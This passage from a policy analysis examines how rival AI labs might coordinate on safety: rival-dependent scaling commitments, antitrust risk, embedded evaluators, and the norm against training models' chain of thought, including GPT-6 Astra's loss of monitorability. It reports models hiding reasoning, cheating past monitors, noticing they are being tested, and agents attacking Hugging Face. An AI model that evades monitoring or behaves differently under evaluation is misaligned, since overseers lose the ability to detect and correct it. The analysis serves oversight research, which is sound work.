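The calculation also assumes that rivals won't respond, but in some of the formal models they slow down too. Williams and Freund think a real pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments to act. Felstead quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic disagreed, arguing that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing.

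There is little evidence on any of this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. A useful test would track whether rivals speed up, cut their testing, or carry on as before when one lab delays a model. Outside assessors would have to apply the same standard to several labs to estimate $R$, and compare the delayed lab's models before and after the delay to see whether the extra time made them safer.

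### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Trigger | What Anthropic must do |
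|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, and delay until it can |
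| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that copying it would cost no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is the situation the company gave as its reason for dropping the old promise. Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but nobody could show that it had failed to do so.

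The commitment to match competitors also lets Anthropic go last, because it applies only when every relevant competitor already has strong safeguards. If all labs adopted the same wording, each could wait for the others forever without breaking its commitment. The contract in the five-developer example avoids this because it binds everyone at once.

Anthropic's commitments also depend on having "strong evidence" about its competitors. If three competitors all had excellent safeguards, and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to prove it, Anthropic would have the evidence it needs about all three only 51% of the time. Evidence about training constraints would be particularly hard to get, because they aren't visible in a finished model. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Since a commitment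 doesn't apply when evidence is missing, secrecy among the labs makes it easier for Anthropic to continue development.

The threshold for highly capable models may be close. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models.

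Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in overall capabilities, measured against the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Further acceleration must also look likely. METR's estimate is close enough to the threshold that the exact wording matters, and Anthropic has revised the wording twice since February. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is fair, but this also means that the company both sets the threshold and decides when it has been met.

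Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 escape clause was similar but could apply sooner, when a rival was only on course to pass a threshold.

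OpenAI's clause is easier to use than Anthropic's current commitments because a rival's release is public and anyone can probe its safeguards. Anthropic has to do more only if it knows what its rivals do in private. Labs will therefore find it easier to justify relaxing their standards than tightening them. If several labs had OpenAI's clause, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their standards, as long as each stayed above the worst lab's. The best part of the clause is the duty to announce the change, since rivals and the public would at least know that a lab had lowered its standards.

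### The calls for a slower pace

Anthropic offered something closer to a joint pause in its June essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successors without human guidance. It wrote that it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A credible pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries, and rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that sceptics saw such warnings as a business strategy to direct regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic kept racing towards it.

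The following month, employees of competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the statement had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of July. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

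They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and no company committed to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge has some value in the all-or-nothing game, where each developer's choice depends on its confidence in the others, but a lab can share its rivals' worries and still not trust them to hold back.

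ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that by mid-September three company heads, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had called for slower development, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, having democratic governments and companies set the pace together, and seeking agreements with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord followed at the end of the month.

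### What Anthropic did in the autumn

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken a more expensive step, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

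Lotz (2026) lists other voluntary steps in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic has paused some model launches and let evaluators into the company. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models. The wait should be a fairly small burden, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Dearnaley, who read the essay closely, adds that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

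The delay is the best evidence so far that a leading lab will make a substantial sacrifice in training without a matching promise from its rivals. It is consistent with the February policy. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", and a short delay puts much less of a lab's lead at risk than an open-ended pause. The delay is not itself a constraint on data or rewards, although the extra time could allow for one.

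It is hard to estimate how far the delay would set Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But if Anthropic really is moving twice as fast as before, it could stop all work for six weeks and still make about 1.8 years' worth of progress at its old pace that year. Investors did not seem worried, as the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though the rise may reflect other news.

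Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. The company's schedule from before the decision or its records of computer use would show whether this was so, but outsiders have neither. A different commenter thought an employee would expose a sham, which is plausible, but rivals cannot rely on it.

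Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes how one lab's restraint might spread. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top". Competition for staff could well matter, since a lab can't easily replace good researchers, but the only evidence is his own account.

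In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but doubts the strategy. A company that stays ahead so that others will copy its safety practices also pushes them to build powerful AI faster. Applicants may also name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters.

The embedded evaluators fit Amodei's account fairly well, since Altman promised to copy them within days. But OpenAI had other reasons to agree, as it had just been through a serious hacking incident and was under pressure from the government. Hiring evaluators is also unusually easy to copy, because rivals can see it, it delays nothing by itself, and it doesn't make the product worse. No competitor has to match the six-week delay, but Amodei also asked for a law that would block the training or release of models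 that reach certain capabilities without better safety and security. That partly answers Williams and Freund, who had written in the spring that a company with a collective-action problem ought to lobby harder for regulation.

### Whether rivals may agree to hold back

If labs can't rely on each other's goodwill, they might sign a contract, but in the United States that could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court might see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

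Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Its legal risk depends on how it is set up. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because the labs have made no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market.

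The terms that would make a pact trustworthy also make it legally dangerous. Labs would want firm commitments, notice of each other's test results, verification and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that all of these help prove in court that competitors made an agreement.

Good intentions may not be a legal defense either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general.

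Felstead writes about pauses, but narrower limits on training probably carry less legal risk. If labs agreed to remove text on biological weapons from their training data, they would be restricting one feature that few customers want, and could still release as many models as they liked. A court would have less reason to condemn such an agreement automatically. An agreement to weaken models' hacking skills would be riskier, because customers pay for closely related abilities. So coordination is legally hardest for the constraints that most need it.

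Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of anything OpenAI does alone, including copying Anthropic's evaluators or delaying a model, but a binding pact between companies could still violate antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could use it to explain how they would treat safety agreements. An act of Congress would give companies clearer protection, since companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. The White House accord is voluntary, so it probably offers no such protection.

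### What embedded evaluators could verify

Outside evaluators offer a way around part of this problem. If each lab let them confirm what it was doing, its rivals could decide separately whether to do the same, without signing an agreement.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators could watch models during training, follow decisions about them, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. A model can do damage inside the company before release, and testing the model doesn't show whether the company monitors it properly. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants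 to become an embedded evaluator, but its reasoning is sound.

This access could help verify training constraints because it could include the data and reward code missing from public documents. An evaluator could search a sample of the final dataset for text that should have been removed, and use the training logs to confirm that the lab used that dataset and the reward code. It would be harder to rule out a second training run elsewhere in the company, or later fine-tuning that undid the constraints' effects, so the evaluator would need ongoing access, including to records of all large uses of computing power.

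The early arrangements fall short of this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's account of its own models. The reviewers worked only from that account, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its results.

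METR's 11-week assessment, published in November, shows how difficult publication can be. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Lorica notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

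Anthropic's reason is sensible, since publishing research secrets could speed up the race. But competitors then have to accept the evaluator's judgment without seeing the evidence. That may work for training constraints if everyone trusts the evaluator, who could publish a short verdict on each constraint and keep the evidence private.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few people for the job. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have the state's authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

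More evaluators would help with some of this. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. If the company pays its own evaluators, a rival has reason to discount a favourable report. Anthropic would also need evidence about all its competitors to know whether its promise to match their safeguards applied, and even a perfect evaluator at Anthropic could not provide that.

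## The norm against training a model's visible reasoning

Several rival labs share the norm that a developer should not reward or penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought during training. The developer grades only the answer or action that follows, so that the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good to overseers. A lab can follow this norm and still release as many models as it likes, so the norm is much less restrictive than a promise to pause.

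### How the norm spread

OpenAI followed the rule before anyone recommended it to the industry. When the company released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company did this to protect the reasoning from later pressure to supervise it. He adds that hiding the reasoning also made it harder for competitors to train their own models on it, so the practice had a commercial benefit from the start.

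Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made the wider case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025). They worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, among other places, but wrote as individuals. They asked developers to find ways to measure monitorability, which is roughly how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. They also asked developers to publish the results when they release a model, and to consider them when deciding what to train and deploy.

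Korbak and colleagues listed grading the reasoning as a danger but did not ask for a ban. They warned that firm commitments to preserve the reasoning in its current form might rule out better safety methods. They thought a developer might reasonably grade the reasoning if doing so made the model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association for the largest American labs, turned these concerns into recommendations. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) says developers should, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also recommends that, all else equal, they prefer network designs that cannot reason at length without writing the steps down, at least until researchers have another way to see what a model is doing.

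The brief says that other considerations may override its recommendations. Taken literally, a preference that applies only when all else is equal settles only the cases where a developer gives up nothing by following it. The Frontier Model Forum goes slightly further in one example, where a developer gives up a small gain in capability because it would make the reasoning much harder to read. But the brief doesn't say how large a gain would justify making the reasoning harder to read, so nobody could show that a member had ignored the recommendations.

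OpenAI and Anthropic both say they try to follow the training norm. Anthropic left the subject out of its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, but stated its practice with its next model after researchers complained publicly. As of late 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they follow the norm. Google belongs to the forum, but an industry body's recommendation doesn't show what any one member does in training.

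The Chinese lab DeepSeek openly trained the visible reasoning of R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025. According to DeepSeek's paper on the model, the reward for helpfulness was based only on the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the reward for harmlessness covered the reasoning as well. Another reward favoured reasoning written in one language, which made it easier to read and slightly lowered the model's performance. DeepSeek's paper came out six months before the one by Korbak and colleagues, so DeepSeek wasn't breaking a shared norm. It also graded the reasoning partly for safety, as the SAVeR² method does, so a developer that departs from the norm isn't necessarily being careless.

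### Accidental breaches

A lab can intend to follow the norm and still break it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought (CoT) to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two previous lapses. One was a much smaller error in training Claude Opus 4.6. In the other, Anthropic exposed Opus 4's reasoning to grading, apparently because it did not make clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

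Prevention would probably have been cheap. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, guesses that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. One option is to inspect 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. If 8% are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is

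$$1-0.92^{100}\approx 99.98\%$$

The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, and the same inspection would find it less than 1% of the time.

OpenAI has had similar trouble. It discovered through a new automated system that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

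Both companies deserve credit for publishing their mistakes. But if a lab can break the norm without noticing, even its sincere statement that it follows the norm is weak evidence. An embedded evaluator could get better evidence from a test Redwood Research also suggested. The evaluator would alter the reasoning in a sample of training episodes, leave everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward depends on the reasoning. Few training constraints are this easy to check, provided the lab gives the evaluator access to every reward function it uses.

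### The monitorability tax

Keeping a model's reasoning informative can cost a developer money or make the model less capable. Delaney, Guest and Araujo call this the monitorability tax in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and compare it with the benefit to society. In their view, the size of the tax determines whether voluntary agreements between companies are enough or whether governments have to act, at home or through international agreements.

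The earlier five-developer game shows why size matters. Each adoption was worth 1 to every developer, or 5 in total. Suppose it is also worth 5 to the public.

| Monitorability tax per developer | What would get developers to pay it |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | A norm, since each developer gains by adopting whatever the others do |
| Between 1 and 5 | An enforceable agreement, since all gain if all adopt but each gains more by cheating |
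| Between 5 and 10 | Law, since the developers would lose even if they all kept an agreement |
| Above 10 | Nothing should, since the constraint costs more than it is worth |

If the developers are in different countries, a national law leaves the same problem to be solved between governments.

The training norm itself seems to demand little of developers. Staff must spend some time checking that the reasoning isn't graded by accident, and the developer gives up whatever it could have gained by rewarding the reasoning. R1 would have performed slightly better if its training had left the language of its reasoning alone.

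A developer that wants shorter reasoning to save computing power gives up more by following the norm. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how much shorter reasoning reduces monitorability and how much of the loss further training can reverse. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Another model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 before this training to 3.48 after it.

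The team then rewarded the model for reasoning that makes its answer easier to predict. For a question $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output. The reward for chain $z_i$ with output $o_i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the output and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose the model writes four chains, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the first chain earns $\ln(0.8/0.35)\approx0.83$. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reasoning would carry no information about which answer was coming, and the reward would be zero.

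The method focuses on the least informative chains of thought. It also penalises the model for changing which answers it gives after a given piece of reasoning, so that words don't acquire private meanings. The table gives the results for the model with the most training for brevity.

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 56.3% | 80.2% |
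| Broad knowledge | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, a developer would give up about a fifth of its savings to regain over half of the lost monitorability. The trade-off is much worse in mathematics, where it would give up more than a quarter of the savings to regain less than a quarter of the loss. Accuracy on the knowledge and mathematics tests held steady or improved.

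Those scores are an AI judge's ratings of the reasoning. A separate experiment measured detection directly, using a small coding model that the team had trained under pressure from a monitor. The new training raised the share of the model's cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, though the monitor still missed most of it. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

This method trains the chain of thought, which the norm discourages. It never uses a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't teach the model what a particular overseer is looking for, but a lab that prohibited all rewards on the reasoning could not use it. The warning from Korbak and colleagues about firm commitments looks sensible here. The forum's vaguer wording would not rule out the method.

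A developer can also trade efficiency for monitorability when it runs a model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, discusses replacing a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it needs more computation.

Developers could give up far more by avoiding architectures that hide reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, each token goes through the network's layers once. To continue a long calculation, the model has to write something down and read it back. A looped transformer sends each token through some of the layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026)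 cites studies in which looped designs matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

A developer that kept the ordinary design would then need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance, a tax of 100% to 900%. The savings may well be smaller in the largest models, but the tax could still far exceed the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive.

### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

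On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out evidence an overseer would need. When Astra reasoned at greater length, much of the gap with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, disappeared.

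Astra also relies less on written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on competition mathematics and estimated that, without writing any steps, Astra could solve half of the problems with a difficulty corresponding to 31 minutes of work, compared with less than 4 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the reasoning. If so, the company followed the training norm and still lost much of the monitorability the norm is meant to protect.

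OpenAI had two main reasons for releasing the model anyway. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI therefore spent more on oversight, but the money went to extra monitoring of a model that had become harder to monitor.

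Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, found references to being tested in the model's reasoning in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

It is less clear whether Astra's architecture contributed to the decline. *The Information* reported just before the release that part of the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused the publication of causing undue alarm and said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reported design.

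In the system card, OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't specifically explain why Astra can control the content of its reasoning better than earlier models. It doesn't extend this denial to the overall fall in monitorability. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* reads the denial more broadly, as a claim that recurrent depth didn't cause most or all of the loss of monitorability, and doubts that claim.

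Before OpenAI responded, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The closest written equivalent is the forum's recommendation on architecture, which is too loose for anyone to violate. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the reported design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' reasoning to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July.

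Other critics were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. This fear is reasonable if looping saves as much as the studies suggest, because each rival would have to copy the design or forgo savings that its competitors get. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it.

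Three days after the release, Pachocki replied that OpenAI had tried to keep its rule against supervising the reasoning, but that its ability to rely on the reasoning was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at shaping their own reasoning and at solving problems without it.

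The last of these is especially hard for a voluntary norm to address. If models need fewer written steps because pretraining has improved, a developer can't fix the problem by giving up one convenient technique. It might have to use a less capable model, which is close to the largest tax a safety constraint can impose. Pachocki called for "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until those bars existed. This fits Delaney and colleagues' argument that a larger tax needs a stronger form of coordination.

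### What three labs disclose

If labs will make sacrifices to keep their models monitorable only when their rivals do the same, each needs to know how monitorable the others' models are. Davies and Bearman chose five indicators of monitorability from a list of 21 and checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published on them by mid-October 2026.

| Indicator | What it measures | What the labs report |
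|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the architecture | Some limited sharing, such as giving METR raw reasoning for a pilot study |
| Naturalness | Whether people can read the reasoning | All three report evidence, using different measures |
| Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer | Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests; Google DeepMind doesn't do so systematically |
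| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitor catches | All three report results, with no common benchmark |
| Uplift | How much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as watching actions | All three report comparisons, on different tasks |

No lab reports every indicator, but each indicator has been reported by at least one lab, so complete disclosure looks feasible. The case is somewhat weaker for faithfulness, because no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests for it. The labs also can't be ranked, because their methods differ. Google DeepMind said its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than earlier ones, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, but nobody can tell from these statements whether monitorability has declined as much for either company's models as it has for Astra.

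None of the five indicators directly measures whether a developer graded the reasoning, so a lab could report all of them and still have broken the training norm. Davies and Bearman do recommend testing faithfulness before and after post-training, which might reveal any damage.

They also hope that disclosure will make it embarrassing to let monitorability fall. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra drew a lot of criticism, but the company released the model anyway, which they take as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. This is a slightly unfair test, since OpenAI published the system card on the day of the release and much of the criticism came later. It would be more informative to see whether the criticism affects OpenAI's later models. The criticism could also teach other labs to disclose less.

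A legal duty to report would reduce that danger. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the European Union's code of practice turns the kind of reporting Korbak and colleagues requested into a filing to the EU's AI Office. A regulator would then learn of a decline, though competitors might still not see the evidence.

### Promising a method or a result

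The norm is a promise about how developers train models. Its supporters could extend it to architecture by limiting how much a model can compute between written steps. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure of this, based on work at Google DeepMind, and supports a proposal that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest chain of calculation a model can complete without putting anything into readable words. By a crude count of layers, an ordinary model with 100 layers has a depth of 100, but if it runs 40 of those layers five times, the depth rises to 260.

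Some safety researchers would rather have labs promise a result than follow a norm about training. Under one proposal, a lab would use a model internally only if the lab's monitors could still catch the model after testers deliberately trained it to attempt difficult sabotage. The lab could pass by keeping the reasoning informative, by improving how it inspects the network's internal activity, or in some other way. The proposal would allow methods like that of Anwar and colleagues. It would also have applied to Astra whatever caused the decline, whereas OpenAI could follow the training norm and still release the model.

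The main trouble with promising a result is that the lab learns whether the model passes only after paying to train it. Suppose a training run costs 100, a model with a looped design would earn 150, and a more monitorable one would earn 120. Before training, choosing the monitorable design costs the lab 30. If the lab trains the looped model first and it fails the test, keeping the promise costs 130, because the lab must pay for a second run as well as give up the 30. The people who built the model will then have a strong incentive to argue that the test was too harsh, or that a little extra fine-tuning has solved the problem. The tests also cover only the misbehaviour that someone thought to include.

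A promise about method avoids that argument because the lab makes the choice before it spends the money. But it is harder to persuade a lab to give up a cheaper design before anyone has shown that the design does harm. Evidence of harm may also build up slowly over several models, and by then the lab might depend on the design. Promising both a limit on architecture and a test would help, since the limit would make a failed test less likely and the test would catch a decline with some other cause.

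A firmer promise about method already seems worth having for the training norm alone. Labs would give up little by keeping it, an evaluator can check it, and it could make an exception for training that demonstrably makes the reasoning more informative. Architecture is a much harder case because the savings may be so large that no lab would give them up without an enforceable agreement or a law.

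OpenAI has made a vague promise about results. It pledges in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't specify the limit. If OpenAI published a numerical limit and the test used to measure it, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could commit to the same limit on condition that the others did too. The three labs would first have to agree on how to measure monitorability, and so far each uses its own tests.

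## Standards bodies and the record of voluntary standards elsewhere

A shared measure of monitorability would be a technical standard, a published document that sets requirements or test methods for a whole industry. Standards can ease a collective-action problem because they define what counts as compliance. A developer that promises to filter hazardous data can call almost any clean-up a filter unless a standard specifies which texts to remove and how to test the result. Buyers can then write the standard into contracts, insurers can charge certified companies less, and courts can refer to it when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. Outsiders can also see which companies haven't adopted the standard, because those companies lack the certificate.

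Courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because the two tugs towing them had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Some standards need no enforcement. Nobody gains by making plugs that don't fit other people's sockets. With a safety standard, though, a company can gain by claiming to comply and saving the cost. In the shared-benefit game with five developers, adopting a constraint cost 3 and brought the adopter 1 back. Suppose a certificate also brings extra sales and cheaper insurance worth $m$, and the certification costs $k$. If auditors catch a cheat with probability $v$, and a cheat they catch loses $L$, the gains compared with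 staying out are

$$\text{honest member: } m-k-2 \qquad\qquad \text{cheat: } m-k-vL$$

Honest membership therefore beats staying out only if $m$ exceeds $k+2$, and beats cheating only if $vL$ exceeds 2. Making the certificate more valuable doesn't make honesty more attractive than cheating, because cheating members get the certificate too. If auditors catch one cheating member in ten, $L$ must exceed 20.

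### What AI standards say about training

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Outside auditors certify organisations that meet it. It is a management standard, so an organisation has to write an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibilities and keep records. Several of its 38 listed controls concern training data, for example by having the organisation record where the data came from and define the quality it needs. An organisation can omit a control if it justifies doing so.

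Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned this certificate. A customer can infer that the company has documented procedures for managing AI risk, but not that those procedures keep any particular text or reward out of training.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act. Once the European Commission has formally cited a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. One topic is the quality of training data, so the standards affect training. But the Commission's request covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices, where the main worries about data are errors and bias. It doesn't cover dangerous skills in general-purpose models.

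The committee has also been slow. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards to be ready by April 2025, but they were not. The EU has since postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

NIST, the American standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations find and manage risks without prescribing how to train a model. A 2024 supplement to its secure software guidance recommends checking training data for tampering before use. This measure applies to training, but it mostly protects the developer's own product. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, mainly tests models, usually through voluntary agreements with the labs.

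The Frontier Model Forum's brief on written reasoning comes closest to the subject, but other considerations can override its recommendations. A developer could follow all these bodies' guidance and still choose freely among the constraints tested in the training experiments.

### The European code of practice

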